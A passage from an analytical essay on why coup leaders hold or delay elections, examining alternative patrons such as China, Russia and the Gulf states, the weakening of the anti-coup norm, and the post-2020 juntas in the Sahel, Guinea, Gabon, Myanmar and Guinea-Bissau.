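| Trade and investor confidence | Coups in economies that rely on trade and contracts lead to democracy more often | Moderate, but based on 27 democracies, and Chacha and Powell's main tables leave out aid | Probably not, since trade grew gradually |
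| Popular mobilisation | Coups accompanied by mass protest lead to more democracy | Good for dictatorships in Dahl and Gleditsch's data, but Koehler and Albrecht find the opposite in uprisings | Only if protest became much more common around coups |
| Need for legitimacy | Leaders who overthrow dictators are more willing to hold elections | Mixed | Only if standards of legitimacy changed |
| Rank and political position of the plotters | Coups by political outsiders lead to democracy more often | Weak, since the difference Albrecht and colleagues found could be chance | No, the mix of plotters changed too little |
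| Unity of the army | Juntas leave when the rest of the army won't back them | Suggestive, from 12 transitions | Unknown, since all 12 came after the Cold War |

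## How other patrons offset Western pressure

An alternative patron is a state that gives a coup government money, arms or recognition without asking for elections. Marinov and Goemans explain the rise in elections after 1991 partly by the loss of one such patron, the Soviet Union. If they are right, coup leaders who find a new patron should have less reason to hold elections. Tansey makes that argument in *The Limits of the "Democratic Coup" Thesis*, saying that some coup leaders after the Cold War had powerful backers and could resist pressure from everyone else.

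### What a patron can provide

The most obvious help is money. A coup government that loses aid still has to pay its soldiers and civil servants, and a grant or a deposit in the central bank lets it pay them at once. A loan for a dam is less useful, because the money goes to the builders. It still helps if the government was going to build the dam anyway and can now spend its own money on the army. In *Negotiating over Transparency*, McLean describes how aid given for one purpose frees a government's own funds for another.

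A patron can keep a junta from calling an election by replacing only part of what donors take away. In the worked example, donor pressure reduces the value of staying in power to 0.3, while an election is worth 0.4 to the coup leader. A patron who makes up just over a quarter of the loss raises the value of staying above 0.4, so the leader no longer wants an election. Encouraging a new coup takes more help, because the plotter in that example would act only if he expected staying to be worth at least 0.5. Moderate help can therefore keep an existing junta in office without prompting new coups.

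Officers and officials are more likely to stay loyal to a coup leader they expect to last, and foreign recognition, such as a state visit or a seat at a summit, suggests that he will. This may partly explain why foreign reactions affect how long coup leaders survive, as Thyne and colleagues found. A patron with a veto on the United Nations Security Council can also block sanctions there.

When the American anti-coup clause cuts aid, it usually cuts military assistance. Another patron can supply arms instead, and foreign soldiers can protect a leader from his own army. Juntas in the Sahel have turned to Russia for both. Patrons can also help a ruler watch his opponents. Luongo (2020), in *Taking Liberties*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Chinese company Huawei helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on opposition leaders and the media. He doubts that the equipment inspired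 the repression, since Uganda's government was already repressive, but it probably made repression easier.

### Fiji, Egypt and Cambodia

Fiji is Tansey's clearest example of a patron helping a coup leader avoid an election. Commodore Frank Bainimarama, the head of the armed forces, overthrew the elected government in December 2006. Australia and New Zealand cut military ties and imposed travel bans on the new rulers. Bainimarama promised Pacific leaders an election by March 2009 but did not hold one by then. The Pacific Islands Forum suspended Fiji that May, and the Commonwealth did the same in September.

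China lent money to Bainimarama's government and supported it politically. Xi Jinping, then China's vice-president, visited Fiji in February 2009, a few weeks before the deadline that Bainimarama missed. Fiji did not hold an election until September 2014, when Bainimarama's party won.

The order of events fits Tansey's argument, but China may have had little Western aid to replace. Aid made up only a few per cent of Fiji's economy, well below Marinov and Goemans's 6 per cent threshold. Australia and New Zealand aimed their sanctions mainly at the people in charge and kept funding health and education. Bainimarama might have put off elections until 2014 even without Chinese loans.

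In Egypt, the sums were much larger. The army removed President Mohamed Morsi on 3 July 2013, and within days Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had offered the new government $12 billion in aid. That figure also appears in Tansey's OUPblog post *Contrary to recent reports, coups are not a catalyst for democracy*, a short version of his argument. The United States was giving Egypt about $1.5 billion a year, most of it for the army, so the Gulf offer was worth about eight years of American aid. Much of the Gulf aid came as cash, central bank deposits and fuel, which a government can use straight away. In August the Saudi foreign minister said publicly that Arab countries would make up for any aid that others cut.

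The United States never really tested whether it could influence Egypt's generals. It avoided calling their takeover a coup, which would have triggered an automatic cut in aid. In October 2013 it withheld some large weapons, including fighter jets, but released them in 2015. The American government had its own reasons for caution. Luongo, drawing on work by the political scientist Jason Brownlee, mentions its wish to prevent an Arab-Israeli war and keep steady relations with Gulf oil producers. Gulf money may have added to that caution, because the Saudis had promised to replace any aid that was cut, so a cut would have angered the generals without costing them much.

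The Egyptian case therefore doesn't show whether American pressure failed because a rival replaced the money or because the United States didn't want to press. The African Union was firmer at first and suspended Egypt. But it readmitted the country in June 2014, after General Sisi had won the presidency, although the Union's charter bars coup leaders from standing in post-coup elections.

Cambodia is a better example of a donor that lacked the will to keep up the pressure. In July 1997 Hun Sen, one of the country's two prime ministers, used troops to drive out the other, Prince Norodom Ranariddh. The United States suspended much of its aid, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) postponed Cambodia's admission. Japan, the largest donor, also stopped its aid but resumed it within weeks, so nobody had to replace that money. The example is imperfect because China also supported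 Hun Sen.

Japan helped negotiate the terms on which Ranariddh could return and take part in the July 1998 election. This gives some support to the argument that donors keep more influence by staying involved. However, Cambodia had last held an election in 1993 and its parliament had a five-year term, so the 1998 vote was due anyway.

| Coup | What democratic donors did | Who else helped | Time until the next national election | Winner |
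|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, July 1997 | Japan resumed aid within weeks, while the United States suspended much of its own | China | 1 year | Hun Sen's party |
| Fiji, December 2006 | Australia and New Zealand imposed sanctions | China | 7 years and 9 months | Bainimarama's party |
| Egypt, July 2013 | The United States avoided the word "coup" and continued most aid | Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait | 11 months | Sisi |

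Only Fiji waited long for an election. Egypt and Cambodia voted within about a year, so both would count as successes in a study of how quickly elections follow coups. Support from abroad may have affected the kind of election rather than its timing. A leader whose finances are secure and whose opponents are in prison or exile has little to fear from a vote, and holding one makes it easier for foreign governments to deal with him.

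Case studies like these show how foreign support could have worked, by tracing who offered what, when they offered it and what the coup leader did next. They can't show how often such support decides the outcome, because Tansey picked cases in which coup leaders had support and kept power. In Sudan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates promised $3 billion to the officers who removed Omar al-Bashir in April 2019. Protests continued, and by August those officers had agreed to share power with civilians. To find out how often patrons succeed, a study would also need to count cases like Sudan and coup leaders who survived without a patron.

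### Does Chinese money weaken Western conditions?

Most statistical work on alternative patrons is about China, which openly rejects political conditions. In 2018 Xi said China would not interfere in African countries' internal affairs or attach political strings to aid. According to Reset DOC (2019), African heads of state have embraced this approach. Luongo quotes John Magufuli, then Tanzania's president, as saying in 2018 that the good thing about Chinese aid was that it came without conditions. Western donors had just suspended some aid over his government's treatment of gay people, activists and pregnant schoolgirls.

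In a 2017 study of Chinese aid and democracy in Africa, Xiaojun Li extended the argument about the Soviet Union to China. As McLean summarises it, Li argues that recipients with another source of aid have less reason to comply with Western conditions. If Dunning was right about the effect of Soviet competition, a new competitor should again weaken the link between aid and democracy.

Later research on the conditions themselves has had mixed results. McLean cites a 2017 study by Hernandez finding that recipients of Chinese aid get fewer conditions from the World Bank, and a 2020 study by Clarke and Dolan finding that Chinese aid does not affect how strict those conditions are. McLean suspects that both missed something, because a government can use China to bargain with the Bank only if the Bank believes that China would step in.

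McLean measures how believable that is by how closely a country votes with China in the UN General Assembly and by how many Chinese projects it has, using records from AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary. Pakistan scores high on both, with 280 Chinese projects in the period. Argentina got its first Chinese project in 2007 and had 67 by 2017, and its voting record was much further from China's.

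McLean then counts the conditions attached to 807 World Bank projects approved between 2004 and 2017. Some are politically sensitive, such as rules for judges' tenure or a code that opens the budget to scrutiny. Countries whose voting was closer to China's accepted fewer conditions overall and fewer sensitive ones. A country one standard deviation further from China had 1.1 more conditions on public administration, a large difference given that projects with any such conditions had 2.1 on average.

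The number of Chinese projects has a smaller and less certain effect. The published coefficients imply that ten more projects in a year go with about a tenth fewer conditions overall and about a quarter fewer of those on public administration. For conditions on the rule of law, the estimate could easily be due to chance. McLean counted projects instead of adding up their value because AidData has no amount for 38 per cent of them, so a small training scheme counts as much as a railway.

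A general decline in conditions could also explain part of the result. The average World Bank project had 12 conditions at the start of the period and 8 at the end, while Chinese finance was growing. McLean compares each country with itself over time and adjusts for the years from 2012 on, but not for each year separately. If the Bank was reducing its conditions everywhere for reasons unrelated to China, some of that reduction would look like an effect of Chinese aid.

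McLean also finds that countries which vote with the United States get fewer conditions. Egypt raises the same problem, because its friendly government avoided demands without needing a rival donor. The conditions McLean studies also concern budgets and courts, mostly in countries that hadn't just had a coup. The evidence shows that China can improve a government's bargaining position, but we can't assume that a junta would get the same benefit when donors are demanding an election.

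Luongo's working paper, written when he was an undergraduate, looks at what African governments did between 1992 and 2016 rather than what they agreed to. Those that did more of their trade with China were less likely to improve their protection of civil liberties, but no more likely to restrict them. Luongo's explanation is that China removes a reason to liberalise without giving governments a reason to become harsher. Removing that reason would be enough to help a junta that already rules without elections continue to do so. But the link could also run the other way, if rulers who never meant to liberalise preferred to do business with China.

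The wider literature that Luongo reviews is also divided. Julia Bader (2015) found that autocratic regimes last longer when they depend on China as an export market. Brownlee (2017) looked for signs that authoritarian powers were spreading their form of government and found only one successful case, Venezuela's support for Daniel Ortega in Nicaragua. He found no general relationship between ties to such powers and democratic decline, except for a slight tendency among African countries connected with China, where more democracies broke down than survived.

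The effect of Chinese money on democracy may depend on who receives it. *Political Effects of China's International Lending on Recipient Countries*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, summarises a 2022 working paper by Gregory Caskey. Caskey finds that Chinese lending makes democracies more democratic and autocracies more autocratic, with a stronger effect in autocracies. The brief attributes this to secretive loans, which benefit rulers who face few checks on their power. Most coup leaders face few checks, so the results for autocracies probably better indicate how they would use the money.

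Chinese projects don't seem to turn the public against democracy. An article in D+C, a development magazine, reports on surveys from 940 regions in 18 Latin American countries. About 16 per cent of the regions received a Chinese project. Support for democracy rose soon after the projects arrived and was still higher a decade later. If Chinese money protects coup leaders, it is probably by strengthening their finances, not by changing what people want. The surveys measure opinions, though, and Latin America has had few recent coups.

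None of these studies tests the question directly. A researcher would need to compare coup governments that lost similar amounts of Western aid, some with an alternative patron and some without, and see which held elections. There may be too few recent coups to do this very precisely.

### Was the norm against coups fading?

Foreign governments can also become more tolerant of coups without any patron offering money. Tansey (2017), in *The Fading of the Anti-Coup Norm*, describes how a norm against coups developed from the early 1990s and entered the rules of international organisations. On paper, it came to require outsiders to help restore ousted leaders and to keep coup leaders out of politics afterwards. Tansey argues that governments did not meet these requirements and that the norm remained limited.

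*Silent Guns*, published by Political Violence at a Glance later in 2017, was more optimistic. Africa had gone two years without a coup, and the article cites research finding that the African Union's norm against coups had grown stronger over time. Its main example is Burkina Faso, where the presidential guard seized power from an interim government in September 2015. The African Union suspended the country the next day and imposed travel bans and asset seizures on the plotters. ECOWAS drew up terms for their surrender. Unions, students and political parties also opposed the takeover, which collapsed within about a week.

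Burkina Faso shows how quickly outsiders could act when they agreed and no foreign government openly backed the plotters. But opposition inside the country was also strong, so it is hard to say how much the sanctions mattered. Two years without a coup are also weak evidence of a trend. If coups in Africa happened at random, at an average of one a year, about 14 per cent of two-year periods would have none.

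The quiet period ended in November 2017, when Zimbabwe's army forced out Robert Mugabe. The African Union did not suspend Zimbabwe, which supports Tansey's view that governments applied the norm against coups selectively. Hidaka's data on coup leaders' justifications suggest that the norm had begun to weaken well before Tansey wrote.

*Contesting the Anti-Coup Norm*, a later paper by Plunkett and Tansey, accepts evidence that the norm has helped to reduce coup attempts, but treats it as something governments still argue over. Some promote it, some resist it, and others ("norm waverers") could go either way. After Myanmar's coup in February 2021, both sides tried to win over ASEAN. ASEAN made commitments under outside pressure, but Plunkett and Tansey conclude that it was protecting its reputation and was not deeply committed to opposing coups. A patron can therefore help a junta by persuading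 the junta's neighbours to do as little as possible, which costs much less than replacing its aid.

The number of coups is a poor measure of the norm's strength, because coups depend on many things besides foreign opinion. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) denies that coups are making a comeback but warns that the norms against them are starting to erode. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, points out that Africa had more successful coups in 2021 than in any year since 1999, even though the African Union's rules remained in force.

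### Less aid to withhold

Parks (2024), in *Competing with Belt and Road 2.0*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China was the world's largest single source of international development finance. But much of that finance is for building infrastructure, so a junta would find it hard to use in place of lost aid for immediate expenses such as army pay. The European Democracy Hub's *China's Development Playbook* reports that China has moved away from large state loans towards more commercial finance for infrastructure. In 2024 it issued $6.1 billion in bank loans, compared with over $120 billion in contracts under the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme.

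Meanwhile, Western donors have less aid to withhold. According to the same report, the 17 largest donors gave $198.7 billion in development aid in 2024, down from $213.1 billion the year before. The report projects a further drop of $31.1 billion for 2025, which would leave their aid about a fifth lower than in 2023. If donor pressure in the worked example shrank by the same proportion, staying in power would be worth about 0.38 to the coup leader instead of 0.3. He would still prefer an election worth 0.4, but only slightly, so very little help from a patron could change his mind.

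## The record of coups since 2020

Between August 2020 and November 2025, soldiers or other insiders seized power twelve times in ten countries, if Chad counts. By December 2026, four of those countries had held national elections, and in all four the coup leader was president afterwards.

Ten of the twelve coups appear in Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025), a list by the news agency AFP. The other two are Myanmar's and the disputed case of Chad. When President Idriss Déby died of battle wounds in April 2021, Chad's constitution called for the speaker of parliament to take over. Instead, a council of generals led by Déby's son Mahamat suspended the constitution and took power. In The Conversation's *Military coups in Africa*, Elischer counts this among recent military interventions, but the African Union never suspended Chad. In *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, Yekple and Mitkov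 (2026) cite Powell and Thyne's data for eleven African coups from 2020 to 2025. AFP lists one fewer, probably because it leaves out Chad.

Later attempts in Benin, in December 2025, and in Niger, in August 2026, failed.

| Coup | First promised election | Position in December 2026 | Did the coup leader run and win? | Aid before the coup, as a share of GDP | Main patron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
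| Mali, August 2020 | February 2022 | No election before the second coup | No vote | Above 6% | None at first |
| Myanmar, February 2021 | 2022, after a one-year emergency | Voted December 2025 to January 2026 | Parliament made him president | Below 6% | China and Russia |
| Chad, April 2021 (disputed) | October 2022 | Voted May 2024 | Yes | About 6% | France |
| Mali, May 2021 | February 2022 | No election, mandate until at least 2030 | No vote | Above 6% | Russia |
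| Guinea, September 2021 | 2025 | Voted December 2025 | Yes | Below 6% | No single patron |
| Sudan, October 2021 | July 2023 | No election, civil war since April 2023 | No vote | Unclear | Egypt |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | 2025 | No election before the second coup | No vote | Above 6% | None |
| Burkina Faso, September 2022 | July 2024 | No election, transition extended to July 2029 | No vote | Above 6% | Russia |
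| Niger, July 2023 | August 2026 | No election, transition extended to 2030 | No vote | Above 6% | Russia |
| Gabon, August 2023 | August 2025 | Voted April 2025 | Yes | Below 6% | France |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | By October 2027 | Vote proposed for October 2027 | No vote yet | About 6% | Russia, increasingly |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | December 2026 | Vote moved to November 2028 | No vote yet | Above 6% | None clear |

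The aid column is approximate and covers official aid from all donors, so it shows only roughly whether each country was above or below Marinov and Goemans's 6 per cent threshold. Sudan's currency collapsed in the years before its coup, which makes its percentage unreliable. The choice of main patron is partly a judgement.

News reports also disagree about which election date a junta first promised, because some give a later replacement date. AFP reports that Mali's officers promised a vote for February 2024, but TimesLIVE's *Mali national dialogue recommends naming junta leader Goita president* (2025) gives their original date as February 2022. Measuring from replacement dates understates how long juntas delayed elections.

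### The five-year test

*Coups and Democracy* measures whether a competitive election followed a coup within five years, and six of the coups since 2020 are old enough to count. Chad, Guinea and Myanmar voted in time. Mali did not after either of its coups, and neither did Sudan. Gabon has also voted, but its coup is less than five years old, and counting early successes while slower countries still have time left would inflate the rate.

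Three out of six is 50 per cent, compared with 27 per cent before 1991 and 72 per cent from 1991 to 2006. But six cases are too few to tell which of the two earlier rates is closer to the present one. If the true rate were still 72 per cent, three or fewer out of six would occur about 22 per cent of the time. If it had gone back to 27 per cent, three or more would occur about 20 per cent of the time.

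The result also depends on how strictly we count. Myanmar finished voting in late January 2026, about a week before the five-year limit. Several parties took part, but the main opposition parties either could not run or refused to, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Myanmar's parliament elects ruling general as president, keeping the army in charge* (2026). The Associated Press' *Myanmar's president outlines policy road map, criticises ASEAN peace plan* (2026) reports that fighting also kept 102 townships from voting. If we reject Myanmar's vote and drop Chad from the list of coups, only one of five coups passes. If the rate were still 72 per cent, the chance of one success or none would be about 2 per cent.

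Next month will mark five years since the January 2022 coup in Burkina Faso, with no election expected. Under present plans, Burkina Faso's second junta and Niger's will also go five years without an election, while Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau will vote within that time. If these plans hold, six of the twelve coups will have been followed by an election within five years, a rate about midway between those during and after the Cold War.

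### Coup leaders who win

The clearest difference from the 1990s is who governs after the election. In *Coups and Democracy*, coup leaders were out of power after 76 per cent of post-Cold War elections. All four coup leaders who have held elections since 2020 stayed in power. If each had a 76 per cent chance of being out of power, all four would stay only about once in 300 times. Counting only the two clearest cases, Guinea and Gabon, the chance of both leaders staying would still be only about 6 per cent.

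Brice Oligui Nguema won Gabon's presidency with 94.85 per cent of the vote. In Myanmar, parliament elected General Min Aung Hlaing president with 429 of 584 votes. Army appointees and military-backed parties held most of the seats, so he was unlikely to lose. He took office in April 2026 and left for a state visit to China two months later, according to Xinhua's *Profile* (2026).

Powell (2024), in *The Return of Military Regimes*, noticed the same change in how soldiers leave office. African juntas used to hand over to a civilian quickly, even if an officer planned to run for office later. After 2021 none did, and Powell wrote that the armed forces no longer saw a need to pretend. Gabon and Guinea voted after his post was published, and in both countries the junta leader became president without any period of civilian rule.

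Leaders who expect to lose may now postpone the vote, which would partly explain the missed dates in the table. It would also help explain the four victories, because most of the elections held would be ones the leader expected to win. In the 1990s, a leader who expected to lose might have held the election anyway because he needed the aid.

### The 2.4-year average

News reports often compare the current juntas with an African average of 2.4 years from coup to election. Eurasia Review's *Africa* credits the figure to the political scientists Giovanni Carbone and Alessandro Pellegata and says it covers 33 coups over 36 years. Their academic study, *Better Days to Come?* (Carbone and Pellegata 2025), covers 94 successful coups in sub-Saharan Africa from 1960 to 2023.

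Eurasia Review describes the 2.4 years in one place as the delay before elections and in another as the time before a "return to democracy". The first is more likely to be right. Carbone and Pellegata found that elections often returned after coups but hardly ever brought democratic progress, so an average time to democracy would be hard to calculate from their cases.

An average of this kind can also omit the longest delays, because it includes only juntas that have held an election. Chad took 3.0 years to vote, Guinea 4.3 and Gabon 1.6, for an average of 3.0 years. That is only slightly slower than the supposed norm, but it leaves out Mali, Sudan, Burkina Faso and Niger, which have not yet voted. Comparing the share of countries that have voted within a fixed number of years after a coup avoids this problem.

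### Niger

Outside pressure should have had a good chance of working in Niger, because the country still depended heavily on aid. Foreign aid paid for about 40 per cent of its budget in 2023, half the share reported in 1999, when Major Wanké gave up power within the year.

General Abdourahamane Tchiani, the head of Niger's presidential guard, overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023. ECOWAS gave him a week to reinstate Bazoum or face possible military action. It closed borders, froze assets and suspended financial transactions, and Nigeria cut off its electricity exports to Niger. The EU stopped its budget support. By October the junta had cut its planned spending for the year by about 40 per cent because of the sanctions.

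ECOWAS's threat to invade Niger failed before its sanctions did. IPS Journal recounts that Mali and Burkina Faso promised to help defend the junta, and ECOWAS's deadline passed without an invasion. In August 2023, the junta's leader, Tchiani, announced that the transition would last no more than three years. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024 without having secured an election date. In March 2025, the junta gave itself at least five more years.

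ECOWAS's demands may have mattered as much as the amount of pressure it applied. Donors in 1999 had asked Wanké for an election, which he could survive and might even welcome. ECOWAS first demanded that Tchiani reinstate Bazoum, which would have left Tchiani without power and perhaps in prison. Making it less attractive to stay in power achieves nothing if the only alternative is worse. ECOWAS asked for a short transition instead at the end of 2023, but by then Tchiani had survived the worst of the sanctions.

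New partners replaced some of the support that Niger's military ruler had lost. French troops left in December 2023 and American troops in 2024. Russian military instructors arrived in April 2024, the same month that China's state oil company agreed to pay Niger $400 million in advance for crude oil.

Russian troops helped Niger's junta fight a mutiny on 29 August 2026. Soldiers angry about mounting losses to jihadists seized part of the air base at Niamey's airport and fought near the presidential palace. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that the mutineers outnumbered the presidential guard sent against them and held out for hours. Then Russia's Africa Corps, the defence ministry force that took over from the Wagner mercenary group, intervened on the ground and from the air. The corps has only an estimated 200 to 300 people in Niger,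 mainly to protect the junta.

Hoyle and his colleague compared 12 transitions and found that juntas left power when the rest of the army wouldn't back them. Foreign troops who will fight mutineers can keep a leader in office after part of his army has turned on him, but they can't remove the mutineers' grievance. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Salah Ben Hammou calls the mutiny the most significant challenge to Tchiani since 2023. It came in the month by which Tchiani had first promised to leave.

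### Guinea

Guinea's junta held the election that outsiders wanted, but it was late and the junta's leader was almost certain to win. Lieutenant-Colonel Mamady Doumbouya overthrew President Alpha Condé in September 2021. Condé had changed the constitution the year before to allow himself a third term. ECOWAS suspended Guinea and imposed travel bans and asset freezes on the junta.

Guinea's officers first proposed a transition of about three years, counted from 2022. ECOWAS bargained them down to two, which put the election at the end of 2024, but they missed that date. Voters approved a new constitution in September 2025, and the presidential election followed on 28 December. The coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, won with about 87 per cent of the vote. Alpha Condé, the president he had overthrown, and the main opposition leader, Cellou Dalein Diallo, were both in exile.

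The junta's 2021 charter had barred its members from standing for election, as the African Union's Charter also does. The new constitution removed that ban and lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven. ECOWAS declared the transition complete in January 2026 and lifted its remaining sanctions.

When a coup leader is almost certain to win an election, even mild pressure could be enough to get him to hold one. Sanctions may well have brought Guinea's election forward, or prevented a longer delay, but Doumbouya gave up very little by holding it.

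In Gabon, Oligui Nguema had already run for president despite the African Union's rule against coup leaders standing for election, and the Union readmitted Gabon within weeks of his victory. Guinea's junta could reasonably conclude that it would regain its standing by holding an election, even one it had no risk of losing.

### Guinea-Bissau

The junta in Guinea-Bissau took power by halting a presidential election after people had voted. The vote took place on 23 November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his challenger, Fernando Dias, claimed victory. On 26 November, the day before officials were due to announce results, officers arrested Embaló and suspended the electoral process. The next day General Horta Inta-A, the army chief of staff, took an oath to lead the country for one year.

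Opponents suspected that Embaló had arranged his own overthrow to avoid defeat. Inta-A had been close to him in recent years, according to Vanguard's *G/Bissau military appoints general as strongman following coup* (2025). IPS Journal also mentions the allegations. If the allegations are true, this was an unusual self-coup because it put somebody else in office.

ECOWAS could have insisted on the results of the November election, which its own observers had called free and transparent. At its December summit it rejected the junta's transition programme and threatened sanctions against individuals, as TRT World reported. In January 2026 Sierra Leone's president, Julius Maada Bio, led a delegation to Bissau to ask for a shorter transition. Later that month the junta set new elections for 6 December, according to Anews (2026). ECOWAS then shifted to supporting a transitional government, which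 meant giving up on the November result.

The December elections were also postponed. In October the prime minister said that conditions were not in place, and on 26 November 2026, the first anniversary of the coup, Inta-A moved them to 26 November 2028. In his decree he cited a lack of the "technical, material and financial conditions" for a credible vote, according to the Associated Press (2026). In the meantime the junta had cracked down on political parties, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026).

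The claim about money may be partly true, because very poor countries often rely on donors to pay for elections. A donor that suspends aid after a coup can therefore give the junta an excuse for delay, unless it sets aside separate funds for the vote. But the same country had managed to hold an election a year earlier, and officials only had to announce the results.

Guinea-Bissau's previous successful coup, in April 2012, is a rough comparison. Officers also interrupted a presidential election then, between its two rounds. They let a civilian become interim president, and the country voted in April 2014, two years after the coup and a year later than first planned. This time a general is in charge and the planned wait is three years. The country has depended on aid throughout, so dependence alone can't explain the difference.

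### Russia and the other patrons

The most popular explanation for the Sahel juntas' refusal to leave power is their turn to Russia, and the order of events in Mali supports it. Wagner fighters began arriving in December 2021. Within weeks, the junta proposed delaying the February 2022 election by almost four years, and ECOWAS closed its members' borders with Mali and cut it off from regional finance.

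Those sanctions had an effect at first. In July 2022 the junta promised to hand over power by March 2024, and ECOWAS lifted the main penalties in return. The officers then missed that date as well, as TV5MONDE's *Mali* recounts, and ECOWAS had to start again. Under the American clause, by contrast, aid to a government normally resumes only after an elected government takes office, which gives a junta a reason to hold the election.

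In Burkina Faso and Niger, Russian soldiers also arrived before the juntas openly abandoned their original timetables. A small Russian force reached Burkina Faso in January 2024, and the junta extended its rule by five years that May. Niger's junta extended its rule 11 months after the first Russian instructors arrived.

Russian support arrived after the coups, so it can't explain why they happened unless the plotters expected it. Russia also didn't replace most of the lost money. Mali and Burkina Faso are large gold producers, and the gold price more than doubled between early 2023 and late 2025, which gave both governments revenue that no foreign government controlled.

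Russian protection has also done little for the countries themselves. In April 2026 a suicide bomber killed Mali's defence minister, Sadio Camara, during coordinated attacks by jihadists and Tuareg separatists, and jihadists then blockaded the capital. The Associated Press' *Mali's Junta Leader Takes Over Defense Ministry After the Minister Was Killed* (2026) cites analysts who say security has worsened since the junta turned to Russia. But General Assimi Goïta was still in charge on 9 November, when he received Senegal's foreign minister, according to The Rio Times' *Senegal Sends Envoy to Mali's Junta Leader* (2026).

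Senegal was then chairing ECOWAS, which Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger had left in January 2025 to form their own Alliance of Sahel States. ECOWAS can no longer suspend them and now has to negotiate with them as neighbours. The African Union has softened its demands too. The chairman of its Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, visited Ouagadougou in July 2026 and asked the government to open political space and hold elections at the end of the transition (Amoussou, 2026, *Burkina Faso : l'Union africaine exhorte à la tenue d'élections après la Transition*). The transition runs until 2029. Three months before the visit, Captain Ibrahim Traoré had told his people that "democracy isn't for us" (allAfrica, 2026, *Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy*).

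Russian support can't explain the whole record, since Guinea, Gabon, Chad and Guinea-Bissau had other allies or no particular ally. It explains the juntas that refuse to hold elections much better than those that hold them and win.

### Security and migration

Western governments had reasons to be lenient with some coup leaders. Chad's army was France's main African partner against jihadists, and President Macron attended Idriss Déby's funeral three days after the generals took over. Neither France nor the African Union punished the new military council, although its leader, Mahamat Déby, later broke his promise to hold elections within 18 months.

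In Niger, the United States had about a thousand troops and a large drone base at Agadez. It waited until October 2023, 11 weeks after the coup, to make the finding of a coup that triggers its anti-coup clause. European governments also valued Niger for a 2015 law against transporting migrants north. The junta repealed the law that November, which reminded the EU how useful Niger's cooperation had been.

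These interests can help explain why Chad was punished less severely than Mali or Niger. They explain a change after 2020 less well, because France and the United States had already been fighting jihadists in the region for years, and Europe's concern about migration peaked in 2015. Competition with Russia may have strengthened these interests. A donor that fears driving a junta towards Russia faces much the same choice as it did during the Cold War.

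### The aid cuts

Donors also lost influence in 2025, when they cut aid for reasons unrelated to coups. The Trump administration froze most American foreign aid that January, cancelled more than four fifths of the programmes run by USAID, the American aid agency, and closed the agency on 1 July. Several European governments cut aid too.

Sub-Saharan Africa stood to lose more than most regions. In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which collects aid figures from the main donors, projected that direct aid from donor governments to the region would fall by 16 to 28 per cent that year, while aid as a whole would fall by 9 to 17 per cent.

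Most of the broken promises to hold elections came before the American aid cuts. Mali missed its original date in 2022, Sudan in 2023 and Burkina Faso in 2024. Only Niger's extension, in March 2025, came during the cuts. A junta has little reason to fear losing aid that will disappear anyway, but donors had already suspended much of Niger's aid by then.

The United States also kept using the anti-coup clause in the early years, applying it after the coups in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, but not in Chad. Because these countries were already under restriction, the later cuts removed less of the government aid that an election could have restored, but they still reduced the reward for complying.

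Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau are the only countries on the list whose coups came after the cuts. One has broken its first promise, and it is too early to tell whether the other will keep its own. The cuts came too late to have started the decline in pressure, though they may matter a great deal for future coups.

### Popular hostility to outside pressure

Sanctions can strengthen a coup leader if people blame the foreigners who impose them. After ECOWAS closed its borders with Mali in January 2022, large crowds in Bamako protested against it. In Niger, supporters of the coup filled a stadium on the day the ECOWAS ultimatum ran out. IPS Journal notes that many people in both countries had welcomed the coups as a relief from corrupt and ineffective civilian rule, and that sanctions on Niger hurt a population of over 25 million.

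In the formal model, such anger raises the value of staying in power, because a popular junta is less likely to lose control. It also makes concessions more politically damaging. A leader who has told crowds that he is defending the country's independence can't easily announce an election because ECOWAS asked for one.

People can support a coup without supporting long military rule. Yekple and Mitkov argue that Africans want soldiers to remove bad leaders and then go back to barracks. Crowds are also a poor measure of opinion where the government arrests its critics. In April 2026, Africanews' *Burkina Faso's Traoré rejects democracy, extends military rule* reported that the junta had dissolved the electoral commission and banned all parties, so nobody can tell how Traoré would do in an election against an opponent.

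Myanmar is the clearest exception. Huge numbers of people protested against the generals, and many took up arms, but the junta still stayed in power for almost five years before organising a vote. China and Russia supported it while Western governments imposed sanctions, so the delay is consistent with foreign patronage but not with popular backing.

### What the timing can separate

At least in the Sahel, alternative patrons and public hostility fit the dates better than Western security interests or aid cuts do. The first two were present when Mali's junta first refused to leave, and again in Niger. Western security interests were already there before the refusal, and the large aid cuts came later.

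Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger all had Russian help, governments hostile to France, public anger at ECOWAS and a jihadist insurgency that made a national election hard to organise. Guinea and Gabon had no such insurgency and no Russian troops protecting the junta, and both have held elections. Either difference could be the reason, so these cases can't show how much each factor mattered. The three Sahel juntas also copied and defended one another, so they can't be counted as three independent cases.

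The defiance of Niger's junta may have helped other juntas as well. *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa* describes how Tchiani refused to back down and consolidated his power despite sanctions and the threat of force. If officers elsewhere learned from his example, a cause that operated only in Niger could have affected what happened in Guinea-Bissau two years later.

Madagascar comes closest to a case where the effects of Russian help can be seen apart from those of insurgency, because it is moving towards Russia but has no jihadist war. Colonel Michaël Randrianirina took power in October 2025 after weeks of youth protests, and promised elections within two years. The African Union suspended the country. He has since met President Putin and a Russian general thought to oversee the Africa Corps, according to Europa Press' *La Comisión Electoral de Madagascar fija un referéndum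 constitucional* (2026).

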